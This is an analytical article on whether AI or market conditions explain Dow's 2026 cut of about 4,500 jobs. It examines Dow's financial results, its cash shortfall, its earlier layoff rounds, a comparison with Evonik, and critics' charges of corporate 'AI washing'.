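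Dow (2026) reported that its 2025 sales fell by $3.0 billion, while its cost of sales fell by only $0.9 billion. The $2.1 billion difference is close to the $2.2 billion fall in operating EBITDA. Lower prices caused nearly all of the decline, since total volume was flat. Dow set a record for ethylene production for the third year in a row.

Dow as a whole needed to make about the same amount for less money, so the job cuts were not a response to lower output. AI was only one possible way to lower costs.

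Profits also fell unevenly across Dow's businesses. Operating profit (before interest, tax and exceptional items, but after depreciation and amortisation) fell from $2.4 billion in 2024 to $0.8 billion in 2025 at Packaging & Specialty Plastics, which includes the crackers. Industrial Intermediates & Infrastructure, which makes the polyurethane ingredients, went from a profit of $125 million to a loss of $561 million. Profit at Performance Materials & Coatings slipped from $318 million to $306 million.

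DeYoe asked in January where investors could see the $400 million that Dow said it had saved in 2025. He worried that savings at companies like Dow tend to be "lost to the cycle", and that management then explains how much worse things would have been without them. Fitterling answered that much of the saving was in manufacturing costs, where lower prices had hidden it. His explanation is plausible, because operating EBITDA fell by more than five times the claimed savings, but it also makes the savings hard for an outsider to verify.

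Dow is targeting about $1.3 billion in productivity gains under Transform to Outperform. In 2025, it spent $1.4 billion on selling, general and administrative expenses, and $750 million on research and development. Unless Dow plans to eliminate nearly all of its selling and administrative expenses, a large part of the gains has to come from manufacturing, purchasing, logistics or research. AI that helps with office work could supply only some of them.

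### How much of the loss was write-downs

A write-down is an admission that something a company owns is worth less than its accounts say. It reduces profit, but no cash leaves the company when it happens. Dow's restructuring charges included write-downs as well as severance, which it does have to pay in cash. These are the exceptional items behind its losses before tax:

| Item | Last quarter of 2025 | Full year 2025 |
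|---|---|---|
| Severance and asset charges, 2025 restructuring plan | $41 million | $862 million |
| Write-down of goodwill in polyurethanes and construction chemicals | $690 million | $690 million |
| Write-down of plants in Latin America | $303 million | $303 million |
| Pension settlements | $323 million | $323 million |
| Other items, net | $43 million | $42 million |
| Remaining loss | $148 million | $291 million |
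| Total loss before tax | $1,548 million | $2,511 million |

Restructuring and write-downs, the first three rows of the table, came to $1.86 billion for the year, or 74% of the loss before tax. In the last quarter they came to $1.03 billion, or 67%. The pension charge was a bookkeeping loss from ending some plans in the United States and the United Kingdom. The table includes no severance from Transform to Outperform, because Dow's board did not approve that program until January 2026.

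The write-downs reflected a real loss of value. Goodwill is the amount a company has paid for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets, and Dow wrote it down because it no longer expected the polyurethanes business to earn enough to justify that amount. The business had lost value gradually, but Dow recorded the whole charge in one quarter.

The remaining loss of $291 million was a large drop from 2024, when Dow made a profit of almost $2.0 billion before tax on the same basis.

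### How Dow found the cash

Dow's operations brought in $1.06 billion of cash in 2025. The company spent $2.48 billion on plants and other long-lived assets and paid $1.49 billion in dividends, which left a gap of about $2.9 billion. Dow had also fallen short in 2024, when its capital spending slightly exceeded its cash from operations and it still paid nearly $2 billion in dividends and bought back $494 million of its shares.

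The worst quarter was the second quarter of 2025. Dow (2025) reported a net loss of $801 million, and its operations used up $470 million of cash. It still paid shareholders $496 million that quarter. In July, Dow announced that it would halve the dividend, reducing the annual cost from about $2 billion to about $1 billion. Fitterling said this would give the company more financial flexibility in what he called a "lower-for-longer earnings environment".

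Dow also cut its planned capital spending by $1 billion, from $3.5 billion to $2.5 billion. The new figure was less than $500 million below what it had spent in 2024. About $1 billion of the yearly spending goes on maintenance, which Dow cannot put off for long without making its plants less reliable.

Most of the reduction came from delaying the new cracker in Alberta, which saved cash when Dow needed it but made a good project less profitable. Dow had paused construction in April 2025, and in January 2026 it moved the start of the first phase to late 2029. By then it had already spent about 30% of the project's total capital. Fitterling attributed most of the fall in the expected return to the interest that builds up on this money before the plant can earn anything.

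The largest sum came from Macquarie Asset Management, which paid about $3 billion for a 49% stake in a company that owns and operates infrastructure at Dow sites on the US Gulf Coast. This almost exactly matches the gap between Dow's operating cash and its spending on plants and dividends. But Dow can sell the stake only once, and it now has to share the new company's profits. Dow's payments to outside owners of its subsidiaries rose from $77 million in 2024 to $173 million in 2025.

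Dow raised about $250 million more by selling a line of soil fumigants and its stake in another company. It also issued $2.4 billion of bonds, partly to replace older debt, and persuaded some customers to pay in advance under long-term supply agreements. These advance payments reduce what Dow will collect when it supplies the products later.

On the January call, Zekauskas noted that Dow's $1 billion of operating cash flow seemed to include $450 million from long-term supply agreements and $250 million from divestitures, which would leave only $300 million from ordinary business. He asked Dow's executives whether this was correct and what they expected for 2026.

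Neither Fitterling nor Tate said whether he was right. Tate listed factors that would help in 2026, including the two savings programmes and $1.2 billion that a Canadian court had ordered Nova Chemicals to pay Dow in a dispute over a jointly owned ethylene plant.

Zekauskas seems to have subtracted too much. Dow's cash flow statement lists the money from selling businesses under investing activities, so it was never part of the $1 billion. Subtracting only the advance payments leaves about $600 million, twice his figure. That would still have covered less than half of the year's dividends and none of the spending on plants.

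### The credit rating and the size of the target

Dow's executives said several times that they wanted to keep an investment-grade credit rating, which agencies such as Moody's give to companies they consider fairly unlikely to default. Without it, Dow would probably have to pay more to borrow, and some investors could not buy its bonds. The executives did not say on the October or January calls what the agencies had asked of Dow, or how close it was to losing the rating.

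Dow's debt grew relative to its earnings. The company owed about $16.3 billion at the end of 2024, three times that year's operating EBITDA, and $18.2 billion at the end of 2025, or 5.6 times. Rating agencies adjust such figures in their own ways, but they tend to give this kind of ratio a lot of weight. Dow could improve it by paying off debt or earning more.

Dow was not about to run out of money and could have waited longer for prices to recover. It had $3.8 billion in cash, about $14 billion including available credit lines, and no large debt to repay until 2029. But to wait, it would have had to keep borrowing or selling assets, and in January it expected operating EBITDA of only about $750 million for the first quarter of 2026, almost the same as in the previous quarter.

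According to Quartr's *Dow (DOW) JPMorgan Industrials Conference 2026 summary* (2026), Dow needs $5 billion of EBITDA a year to cover $2.5 billion of capital spending from its own operations, assuming half of EBITDA turns into cash. In 2025, its operating EBITDA was $3.3 billion, and only a third of that turned into cash.

Adding $2 billion to the 2025 figure gives $5.3 billion, just above the break-even level. The $2 billion is roughly what Dow needed to stop spending more than it earned, before paying any dividend, if prices did not recover. Dow has not said it chose the target for this reason, and it also had other savings under way. On the same assumptions, it would need about $7 billion to cover the reduced dividend as well.

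## Were Dow and its rivals already cutting jobs without naming AI?

Dow announced four rounds of job cuts between 2020 and 2025 without mentioning AI in any of the press releases. It blamed the pandemic, a weak economy and high costs in Europe. The German chemical company Evonik is also cutting about a tenth of its jobs and blames weak growth and foreign competition, although it expects digitalisation to help it save money. Dow would therefore probably have cut some jobs in 2026 even without AI. But the 2026 cut is about twice the size of the two 2025 rounds combined, so the earlier rounds are only a rough guide to what Dow would have done.

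Economists use the term "counterfactual" for what would have happened without a supposed cause. Nobody can observe it, but one can look at similar cases in which the cause was weaker or absent. Suppose two bakeries, each with ten bakers, face the same rise in the price of flour. One buys a dough machine and dismisses three bakers, while the other dismisses two without buying a machine. The first bakery would probably have dismissed someone anyway, so it would be wrong to blame the machine for all three job losses. The comparison is less useful if the second bakery pays much higher rent or has bought a machine without telling anyone.

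### Dow's earlier job cuts

| Announced | Roles | Share of workforce | Target | Main reasons Dow gave | AI in the press release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | over 2,000 | about 6% | over $300 million a year by end of 2021 | Slow recovery from Covid-19 | No |
| January 2023 | about 2,000 | 5.3% | $1 billion in 2023 | Uncertain economy, European energy | No |
| January 2025 | about 1,500 | 4.2% | $1 billion a year | Slow economic recovery | No |
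| July 2025 | about 800 | 2.2% | about $200 million a year by 2029 | European costs and demand | No |
| January 2026 | about 4,500 | 13.0% | at least $2 billion a year by end of 2028 | Long downturn, need for a simpler company | Yes |

The targets are not strictly comparable, because the one for 2026 includes growth as well as savings.

In 2020, Dow planned to cut its workforce costs by about 6% because it expected the economy to recover gradually and unevenly from the pandemic (Dow, 2020). It did not say how many jobs it would cut, but the magazine Chemistry World reported more than 2,000 job losses. Dow also closed some plants, cut its capital spending from $2 billion to $1.25 billion, and arranged to sell rail and port facilities for more than $900 million.

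Dow did much the same in 2025. It seems to have a standard response to a bad market, which it was using before ChatGPT existed.

Dow (2023) announced the next round in January 2023 and aimed to save $1 billion that year. It expected half the savings to come from spending less on things like maintenance shutdowns, raw materials and logistics, and half from more lasting changes, including the job cuts, plant closures and "end-to-end process improvements". Three years later Dow again promised to streamline its "end-to-end processes", this time with AI and automation. Dow was therefore already planning to save money by redesigning work in 2023, though the tools may have improved a lot by 2026.

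Dow may also have used AI in these programmes without mentioning it. It had already been using AI for many years, and the earlier savings programme that helped pay for its IT was presumably the 2023 one. Companies had less reason to talk about AI in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, than in 2026, when analysts were asking about it on earnings calls.

In January 2025, a year before Transform to Outperform, Dow (2025) set another $1 billion savings target and blamed a "slower-than-expected macroeconomic recovery". It expected $500–700 million of the savings to come mainly from buying fewer services and using fewer contract workers, so cutting 1,500 of its own roles was the smaller part of the plan. Fitterling was already warning of more cuts if the economy did not improve, saying that Dow would "take further action if necessary" as the year went on. Dow's prices then fell by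 7%.

The further action came in July, when Dow (2025) decided to close three European plants. Two are in Germany: a cracker at Böhlen and a plant at Schkopau that makes chlorine, caustic soda and vinyl. The third, at Barry in Wales, makes siloxanes, the raw material of silicones. These and some smaller closures elsewhere would eliminate about 800 roles. Dow expected to spend about $500 million over four years and to gain about $200 million a year, including $90 million from Barry.

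Dow attributed the closures to Europe's high costs and weak demand. Inspectioneering's *Dow to close three European chemical plants, cut 800 jobs* (2025) also named strict environmental regulation as a pressure on chemical companies there. These closures are the clearest examples of job cuts that don't depend on AI. Operators at Böhlen, for instance, will lose their jobs because the cracker there is closing. Dow said in its latest annual report that it had shut more than 20 high-cost plants and other assets since the downturn began.

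Dow was also announcing cuts more often. The gap between rounds was more than two years from 2020 to 2023, then two years, then five months, then less than seven months. The increase began before Dow mentioned AI, as one would expect if falling earnings were the cause.

### How Dow's headcount changed

| End of year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
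| Employees | 36,500 | 35,700 | 35,700 | 37,800 | 35,900 | 36,000 | 34,600 |

These approximate figures come from Dow's press releases and annual reports, including its report for 2021, except those for 2020 and 2023, which come from Stocknear's financial data page *Dow Inc. (DOW)*.

Dow's headcount soon recovered from the 2020 round. It fell by 800 that year, stayed the same in 2021 and rose by 2,100 in 2022, which left Dow with 1,300 more employees than before the pandemic. Dow had just had its most profitable year in this period and could afford to hire. The 2023 round had a more lasting effect. Headcount fell by 1,900 and stayed almost level the following year.

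Over the six years, Dow announced more than 6,000 job cuts, but its headcount fell by only 1,900. Part of the difference arises because Dow does not plan to close the two German plants until the end of 2027. Most of it probably comes from hiring, since a company may dismiss accountants in Michigan while recruiting engineers in Texas.

If Dow carries out all 4,500 cuts and hires nobody, it will have about 30,100 employees. That drop would be more than twice as large as the one between 2019 and 2025. If plastic prices recover and Dow hires thousands of people again, as it did in 2022, the cuts will look like another response to a bad market. If prices recover and Dow doesn't rehire, it has probably reduced the work it needs people to do, through AI, ordinary automation or simpler procedures, though headcount alone would not show which.

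### What Carter said was different this time

On the January 2026 call, Fitterling asked Carter how Transform to Outperform differed from what Dow had done before. According to the S&P Global Market Intelligence transcript, she repeated that the programme was about growth as well as costs, then named "the scale and the speed" as the first difference from the 2025 programme.

The 2026 plan is larger than the 2025 one, but how much larger depends on the measure. The $2 billion target is twice the $1 billion Dow set out to save in 2025, but Dow plans for only about $1.3 billion of it to come from productivity, which is about a third more than the 2025 target. The 2026 plan cuts three times as many roles.

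Dow therefore seems to be relying much more on payroll cuts for its savings than it did in 2025, when more than half were to come from outside services and contractors. One possible reason is that AI and automation now allow Dow to manage with fewer employees. Another is that it had already made the easier savings, such as canceling outside contracts, and had to look elsewhere. Both may be true, and the size of the cut is not evidence for one over the other.

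The speed is less unusual than Carter suggested. Dow gave itself three years to reach the $2 billion, whereas in 2023 it aimed to save $1 billion in a single year. About half of the $1 billion was to come from short-term measures, such as spending less on maintenance shutdowns, which Dow cannot repeat every year. It might be fairer to say that Dow now wants lasting savings at a pace it used to reach partly with temporary ones.

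Carter gave other differences. The programme would cover "every aspect of the company", and a dedicated team would run it and make sure the gains lasted. Dow would also set new rules to hold people accountable, streamline its processes and review its management structure, including the number of layers.

A company can cut many jobs without AI by removing layers of management. A hypothetical company with 4,096 workers, where every manager supervises four people, needs 1,024 managers for the workers, 256 for those managers, and so on up to one chief executive. That makes 1,365 managers in six layers. If each manager supervised eight people instead, the company would need only 585 managers in four layers. It would have cut 780 jobs, or 14% of all its employees, without automating anything. Few real companies could double the number of people each manager supervises, and Dow has not published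 its own figure.

Carter did not mention AI in this answer, which would have been a natural place to do so if she thought AI was the main difference from 2025. But she had already brought up AI in her presentation and may have seen no need to repeat it. Her answer is evidence that AI was one part of a broader reorganisation, but it doesn't show how large a part.

### Evonik's job cuts

Evonik is a useful comparison because it has faced much of the same weak market under different managers. It makes specialty chemicals, which are usually sold in smaller quantities and for more specific uses than plastics like polyethylene. In June 2026, it announced that it would cut about 3,200 jobs (Evonik, 2026). It had 31,053 employees at the end of 2025, according to Newswav's *German chemicals company Evonik to cut 3,200 more jobs by end 2029*, so the cut is 10.3% of its workforce.

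| | Dow, January 2026 | Evonik, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | about 4,500 | about 3,200 |
| Share of workforce | 13.0% | 10.3% |
| Period | 2026–2028 | 2027–2029 |
| Market reasons given | Long downturn, structural problems in the industry | Weak growth, fiercer competition, European costs |
| Technology named | AI and automation | Digitalisation |

Christian Kullmann, Evonik's chief executive, cited political uncertainty, persistently weak economic growth and increasingly fierce international competition. Eurofound also listed the structural disadvantages of producing in Europe as a cause. Fitterling had complained about most of these problems.

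Evonik was already cutting jobs before this, with a plan to eliminate about 2,800 between October 2023 and the end of 2026, according to its *Efficiency program to continue* (2026). The two rounds come to 6,000 jobs in a little over six years. Dow's three rounds since January 2025 come to 6,800 in four years, so Dow is cutting faster, though it is a slightly larger company.

In September, Nieuws.nl's *Duits chemieconcern Evonik schrapt 3200 banen* (2026) again reported that Evonik was cutting 3,200 of its roughly 31,000 jobs, and added that the company wanted to free money to invest in growing markets. The figures match those from June, so this is probably the same plan rather than another 3,200 cuts.

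Only a small part of Evonik's cut comes from closing plants. The company is giving up its polyester business, which had been unprofitable for several years, according to Chemistry World's *Evonik to cut a further 3200 jobs by 2029*. Leaving polyester accounts for 266 jobs at Witten and 45 at Marl, both in Germany, and 35 in Shanghai. Nearly 90% of the 3,200 jobs must therefore be cut in other ways.

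Evonik wanted "significant efficiency gains" from cost savings, digitisation and outsourcing, according to The Brussels Times' *Chemical group Evonik to cut workforce by 10% by 2029*. It was also considering moving some operations abroad. If Evonik pays another firm to run its payroll, or moves the work to a cheaper country, the job disappears from its German offices but somebody still does it. Carter hinted in January that Dow may be moving some of its work too.

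Digitisation may or may not involve AI, so Evonik is a poor example of a company that did without AI. It better shows that a chemical company in this market might cut a tenth of its jobs and present technology as only one of several ways to do so. Evonik also announced its cuts almost five months after Dow did, when much the same AI products were available to both companies.

The two companies also employ people in different places. About two thirds of Evonik's cuts (2,150 jobs) are in Germany, where energy is expensive. Only 30% of Dow's employees work in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and India, while 49% work in the United States and Canada, where the company has cheap ethane. High European costs explain less of Dow's cut than of Evonik's, yet Dow is cutting a larger share of its workforce. AI could be part of the reason, but so could Dow's greater dependence on plastic prices.

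Evonik is also only one company. Fitterling's estimate that 15% to 20% of Europe's ethylene capacity was closing suggests that several other producers were losing jobs for reasons that have little to do with AI. Those closures mostly affect people who run and maintain plants, so they don't help much in judging how many sales assistants, accountants and managers Dow would have kept if it had never bought an AI system.

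## What did Dow do after January, and what does that show about its reasons?

Dow went on cutting jobs while its profits recovered. War in the Middle East pushed up the price of plastics from March 2026, and Dow's operating EBITDA in the second quarter was more than triple that of a year earlier. By July the company had completed about 55% of the planned job cuts, and it expected Transform to Outperform to bring in more money in 2026 than it had promised. The cuts were therefore more than a way to get through a bad year. Dow may have continued because it wanted permanently lower costs, because AI and simpler processes had reduced the work, or because it had already committed to the cuts. Its results do not show which reason mattered most.

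### The first months of the programme

On 23 April, Dow updated investors on its progress, according to the transcript in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Dow Inc. FQ1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Carter said Dow had begun reviewing about a quarter of its large sites and wanted lasting improvements from all of them within two years. The reviews cover how much product each plant gets from its raw materials, how fully Dow uses the plant, how well it organises maintenance, how much energy it uses and how much it pays outside firms. Carter expected the reviews to deliver more than $400 million of the $1.3 billion in productivity gains.

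That is nearly a third of the productivity target, and much of it doesn't require Dow to employ fewer people. If a plant turns 97% of its ethylene into saleable plastic instead of 96%, Dow earns more with the same operators. Better maintenance could eliminate jobs, though some would be contractors'. AI might help with these improvements, as in Dow's work on its cracker furnaces, but Carter did not say that it had.

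The first site review identified possible improvements worth about $80 million a year, well above what Dow had expected, but Dow had not yet earned these gains. In July, it expected about $50 million from six sites in the second half of the year, according to Webull's (2026) summary of that month's call.

Dow had also started to redesign what it calls "plan to fulfill", the process that runs from forecasting demand through production to delivery. Carter said the managers in charge of such company-wide processes had "shifted from assessment to execution" and Dow was "leveraging technology to simplify workflow". In January, Fitterling had talked about automating this kind of work, and it is the part of the April report most likely to involve AI.

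The only job cuts Carter described in any detail were among senior leaders. She said that changes Dow announced in the first quarter had reduced both their number and their cost by about 20%, but she did not say how many people that was. Senior leaders are among the employees AI is least likely to have replaced in early 2026, and Dow had barely begun to redesign its processes when it announced the cuts. They look more like the removal of management layers that Carter had promised in January than replacement by AI.

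Nobody on the April call mentioned AI or automation, though Carter had brought up both in her prepared remarks three months earlier. The omission is weak evidence that they had become less important to Dow, because the analysts asked about the war, plastic prices and a joint venture in Saudi Arabia, and "technology" could easily include AI.

Fitterling also gave another reason for the programme. Every year, Dow compares its performance with its competitors', and he said this process "ultimately led" to Transform to Outperform. This is compatible with what he said about AI in January, since a company might find that it costs more to run than its rivals and then use AI to lower its costs. But a company that compares poorly with its rivals has a reason to cut costs whether or not AI is available.

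### How the war raised prices

Ships carrying oil and chemicals from the Persian Gulf have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The conflict involving Iran, Israel and the United States severely disrupted that traffic. In March, Fitterling estimated that supply chains would need at least 275 days to recover, and in April he saw no sign that the strait would reopen. Full storage tanks had forced plants in the Gulf to stop, and the plants could not restart until empty ships returned. He also expected crude oil, fuel and fertiliser to leave the Gulf before plastics.

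The disruption helped Dow in two ways. It removed competitors' plastic from the market. Carter said about half of the world's ethylene and polyethylene supply was offline, constrained or directly affected. It also made naphtha scarce and expensive, while the price of the ethane that Dow mostly uses in America barely moved. Dow could therefore charge much more for plastic that cost it about the same to make.

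Polyethylene prices rose by five cents a pound in January and another ten in March. Dow then announced increases of 30 cents for April and 20 cents for May. Its sales outside the Middle East grew by a larger percentage from February to March than ever before.

This came too late to help first-quarter results. Dow (2026) reported a net loss of $445 million and operating EBITDA of $873 million, slightly better than it had forecast in January. About $290 million of the loss came from Sadara, its Saudi joint venture, because Dow had to recognise more of what it might owe as a guarantor of Sadara's debt.

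Dow forecast operating EBITDA of $2 billion for the second quarter. Carter said this assumed that Dow's integrated margin would improve by 26 cents a pound worldwide. If Dow makes 25 billion pounds of plastic a year in the Americas, as in the earlier estimate, an extra 26 cents a pound on three months' production comes to about $1.6 billion, compared with the $500 million that Transform to Outperform was supposed to add in all of 2026.

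### Where the second-quarter profit came from

Dow did better than its forecast. Operating EBITDA was $2,312 million, compared with $703 million in the second quarter of 2025, and the company made a net profit of $802 million (Dow, 2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Dow beats profit estimates on higher polyethylene prices, boosts savings target* (2026) credited both higher prices and cost cuts, but prices were far more important. They rose by 20% from a year earlier, while sales volume fell by 1%. On sales of $10.1 billion, the price increase is worth about $2 billion, which is more than the whole increase in operating EBITDA.

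The results for Dow's three segments point the same way:

| Segment | Change in price | Change in volume | Operating profit, Q2 2025 | Operating profit, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging & Specialty Plastics | +30% | –4% | $71 million | $1,278 million |
| Industrial Intermediates & Infrastructure | +15% | –2% | –$185 million | $246 million |
| Performance Materials & Coatings | +4% | +6% | $152 million | $133 million |

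Dow reported that its savings had helped all three segments, but profit rose most where prices rose most. Performance Materials & Coatings earned slightly less profit than a year earlier, even though it sold more. The comparison is a little unfair to that segment because it also had to pay for maintenance and for closing the siloxanes plant at Barry. Industrial Intermediates & Infrastructure benefited because Dow stopped recording its share of Sadara's losses once they reached the amount Dow was committed to cover.

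Dow's quarterly report to the securities regulator, *Form 10-Q* (2026), reports a $190 million benefit from Transform to Outperform in the first half of 2026. Operating profit rose by about $1.6 billion over the same period, so the programme accounted for roughly an eighth of the improvement. The programme was still ahead of schedule, because in April Dow had expected only $100 million of the year's $500 million benefit to come in the first half.

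In July Dow raised its estimate of what Transform to Outperform would deliver in 2026 by about $200 million, to around $700 million. It also expected more than $1.3 billion from all its "self-help" actions, its name for measures within its own control, including the remaining savings from the 2025 plan. To reach $700 million, Transform to Outperform would have to deliver about $510 million in the second half. According to Webull, Dow expected more than $200 million of that to come from the job cuts and about $50 million from the site reviews. The other $250 million or so would have to come from sources such as growth, purchasing and logistics.

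The higher estimate for 2026 seems to mean that the money will arrive sooner, not that there will be more of it, because Dow still described the overall target as at least $2 billion and the job cuts as approximately 4,500 roles. Quartr's *Dow (DOW) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the deadline for the $2 billion, a year earlier than in Dow's January schedule. Dow may have brought the target forward, or the date may refer to when it will finish making the changes, since a job cut in December 2027 would produce most of its savings in 2028.

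### How many jobs had gone by July

The 55% reported in July would be about 2,500 roles. Dow had about 32,800 employees on 30 June, 1,800 fewer than at the end of 2025. Some of those 1,800 probably left under the earlier plan to cut 1,500 roles, which Dow had substantially completed by then. Any new hires would have made the drop smaller. The change in headcount therefore does not reliably show how many people had lost their jobs under Transform to Outperform.

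The severance figures suggest that many of the affected workers had not yet left, or at least had not yet received their money. By the end of June, Dow had recorded $472 million in severance charges for the programme, between 59% and 79% of what it had expected to spend. But it had paid out only $18 million, enough for between 100 and 135 people at the average payment implied by its January estimate.

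Dow recorded $27 million in severance in the first quarter and $445 million in the second. A company generally records severance once it considers the payments probable and can estimate them, which may be long before it pays anyone. So most of the decisions about job cuts seem to have become firm between April and June, when Dow was having its most profitable quarter in four years.

It is unclear when Dow counts a job cut as complete. The 55% may include people who knew they were leaving but were still at work, posts that Dow left empty when someone retired, and departures in the first weeks of July.

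### Where the savings should show up

In January, Matthew DeYoe asked where investors could see Dow's savings, and the question was no easier to answer in July. If Dow is cutting office jobs, investors would expect to see savings in selling, general and administrative expenses, which include the pay of salespeople, accountants and managers. But these expenses were $535 million in the second quarter, up 54% from $347 million a year earlier, and were up by about a third for the first half.

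In its quarterly report, Dow gave two reasons for the increase, one of which was the cost of carrying out Transform to Outperform. The increase does not include severance, which Dow lists on a separate line, so the company must have been spending on other things, perhaps consultants or new software.

The other reason was higher performance-based pay. When profits rise, Dow pays larger bonuses, and some of them go to the people whose pay is part of these expenses. The war therefore increased costs that the job cuts were supposed to reduce. Suppose a department of ten equally paid people loses one, and the remaining nine each get a bonus worth 15% of their salary. The department now costs more than before, even though Dow has saved one salary.

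Research and development costs followed a similar pattern, rising by 10% in the second quarter because of bonuses but staying flat over the first half because savings offset the extra pay. The most encouraging figure is for cost of sales, which is mostly what Dow spends on making and delivering its products. It fell by 1% in the first half while sales rose by 7%. Dow credited both its cost cuts and cheaper raw materials and energy, but didn't say how much each had contributed.

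DeYoe had worried that falling prices would hide the savings. In 2026 rising prices made them just as hard to see, and operating EBITDA doesn't help much because it leaves out what Dow spent on the programme. An outsider could judge the savings better in a year with ordinary prices and bonuses and no large one-time costs.

### Why the cuts went on after profits returned

By the summer Dow no longer had an urgent need for cash. Its operations brought in $1,324 million in the second quarter. After spending $632 million on plants and other assets and $253 million on dividends, it had about $440 million left. In 2025 it had been about $2.9 billion short. The $18 million of severance paid so far had little effect on the second-quarter figure, though the payments still to come were much larger.

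Dow announced the Dutch job cuts in early June, more than a month after forecasting the $2 billion quarter. Also in June, it restarted a European cracker it had idled in mid-2025, apparently the one at Terneuzen, the largest of the three Dutch sites losing jobs. So Dow was increasing production in Europe at about the time it announced these cuts.

The recovery continued into the autumn. Dow (2026) reported third-quarter sales of $11.3 billion, up 13% from a year earlier. Adjusted earnings were 71 cents a share, according to CFi.CN's *陶氏化学三季度利润大幅超预期 成本削减与价格上涨双驱动* (2026), a Chinese news brief. A year earlier Dow had made an adjusted loss of 19 cents a share. Even so, the company was reviewing whether to keep assets that don't make chemicals, such as pipelines and power and steam plants.

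Dow went ahead with the job cuts after the money came in and tried to get the benefits sooner, which suggests that it hadn't planned them only to get through a cash shortage. Fitterling had told investors in April that "we are not backing off", and *New Dow CEO drives 'transformation' back to profitability amid oil market upheaval* (Blum, 2026) reported in late July that the turnaround was continuing as planned.

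This is much weaker evidence against the longer downturn as a cause. Dow had good reason to think that the high prices would not last nearly as long as the job cuts. In July it forecast operating EBITDA of about $1 billion for the third quarter, less than half what it had just earned, partly because polyethylene prices were already falling. Carter had guessed in April that the disruption would take six to 18 months to resolve. Fitterling expected Dow's European plants to come under pressure again when Middle Eastern supplies returned, and said the war had given the company "a little breathing room".

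There are at least three explanations for why Dow kept going, and they can all be true. The first is that it wanted permanently lower costs. It had been through three bad years, had found that its costs compared poorly with its rivals', and could expect prices to fall again. A company in that position might cut jobs in good times as well as bad. The site reviews and the cut in senior leaders fit this explanation well, and AI isn't needed to explain either.

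The second is that Dow had already committed itself. The board had approved the programme, Dow had promised investors $2 billion, and managers had begun choosing which roles to eliminate. Reversing course would have been awkward because Dow would have had to explain why it no longer needed savings it had described as essential. On 14 April, Dow announced that Carter would succeed Fitterling as chief executive on 1 July, after a "multiyear succession process". This made a reversal even less likely, because Carter had helped to create Transform to Outperform and Fitterling stayed on as executive chair.

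The third is that AI and redesigned processes had reduced the amount of work. If Dow needs only six people to handle orders that used to take ten, it will not rehire the other four just because plastic is expensive. Carter told Blum that the programme was about "changing the work before we change the workforce". Blum also wrote that Dow was relying more on AI and automation as part of having a leaner workforce, though this was his own description, not a quotation from Carter.

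All three explanations predict that Dow would keep cutting jobs after profits returned, so the continued cuts don't help distinguish between them. Similarly, a family might sell its second car when one parent loses a job and not replace it when that parent finds another. The missing car alone wouldn't show whether they had decided to live more cheaply, discovered a good bus route, or already signed the sale contract when the job offer came.

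The order of events makes the third explanation harder to apply to the earliest cuts. Dow only started looking at wider use of AI agents in March and carrying out its process redesigns in April, yet by July it counted more than half of the job cuts as complete. It could have redesigned some work in three or four months, particularly where it already had suitable software, but probably not the work of 2,500 people across a company with so many old computer systems. Many of the early cuts therefore seem more likely to have come from removing management layers and dropping unnecessary tasks, or from expecting AI to make up for the missing staff later. The remaining 45% could be different, because Dow would have had more time to put new systems in place before those people left.

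## Is Dow a case of AI washing?

Dow made a vague claim about AI in January 2026 and some journalists reported a stronger one, but no critic has shown that Dow said anything false. Most complaints about AI washing that winter were about companies in general. Critics who named Dow thought it was using AI to please investors or to excuse poor management. The firm behind a leading count of US layoffs probably attributed all 4,500 job cuts to AI, which goes further than Dow did.

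### Criticism of companies in general

Three weeks before Dow announced its cuts, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) that companies did not seem to be replacing many workers with AI. It also suspected some employers of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", according to Lichtenberg's *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (2026).

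Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of all announced cuts. They blamed market and economic conditions for more than four times as many. Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were replacing large numbers of workers, output per remaining worker should have been growing faster, but it generally wasn't. The firm added that this could change quickly.

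Neither argument is strong evidence about one manufacturer. Even if AI layoffs are rare, Dow's could be among them. The productivity test can also mislead for a single company, because output per employee rises whenever a company cuts jobs and keeps producing as much. In 2025, Dow's sales volume was flat and its headcount fell by about 4%, so it sold about 4% more per employee, even though it attributed that year's job cuts to the economy and European costs.

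Some economists found it implausible that AI had caused so many more job cuts than tariffs, which employers blamed for fewer than 8,000 cuts in 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. Although an employer might well prefer talking about AI to talking about tariffs, Dow's executives had complained openly about tariffs and the trade war throughout 2025.

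*AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, by the research firm Forrester, uses the term AI washing more narrowly, for attributing "financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". Forrester's analysts said they heard every week from clients whose chief executive had decided to replace a fifth of the staff with AI. Nine times out of ten, the client told them it had no tested AI system ready to do the work, according to Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*. This figure comes from conversations with clients who were asking how to replace people with AI, not from a survey, and companies that already had a working system would have had less reason to call.

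The answer to Forrester's question would be mixed for Dow. The company had some working systems when it decided to cut 4,500 roles, but it had barely begun to use AI agents in its company-wide processes.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that companies often say they expect AI to cover the work of the people they dismiss. "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping," he said. He was not talking about Dow, but his description fits much of its January plan. Still, a company can honestly expect AI to take over some work and be wrong. The payments company Klarna slowed its AI-driven job cuts after deciding it had gone too far, according to CFO Dive. Fortune's *AI washing and forever layoffs* (2026) used "AI washing" both for such premature cuts and for vague references to AI that justify layoffs made for other reasons, though only the second practice is inherently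 misleading.

### Criticism of Dow by name

Chemical Processing's *Dow's AI Push* quoted several people from the industry who commented on Dow itself. They were all judging the company from outside.

Richard John Carter, a former senior executive at the German chemical company BASF, called the AI explanation "simply too convenient" and said it was meant to appeal to investors. He argued that AI might make a petrochemical plant 1% or 2% more efficient, which would add little to profits.

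That may underestimate how much a small improvement is worth to a company like Dow. Its costs before depreciation were roughly $37 billion in 2025, so cutting them by 1% would save about $370 million a year, more than a quarter of the gain it wants from productivity. Much of that money, though not all, is spent in plants. His argument about the job cuts is more convincing, because a plant still needs operators even if it wastes less ethylene.

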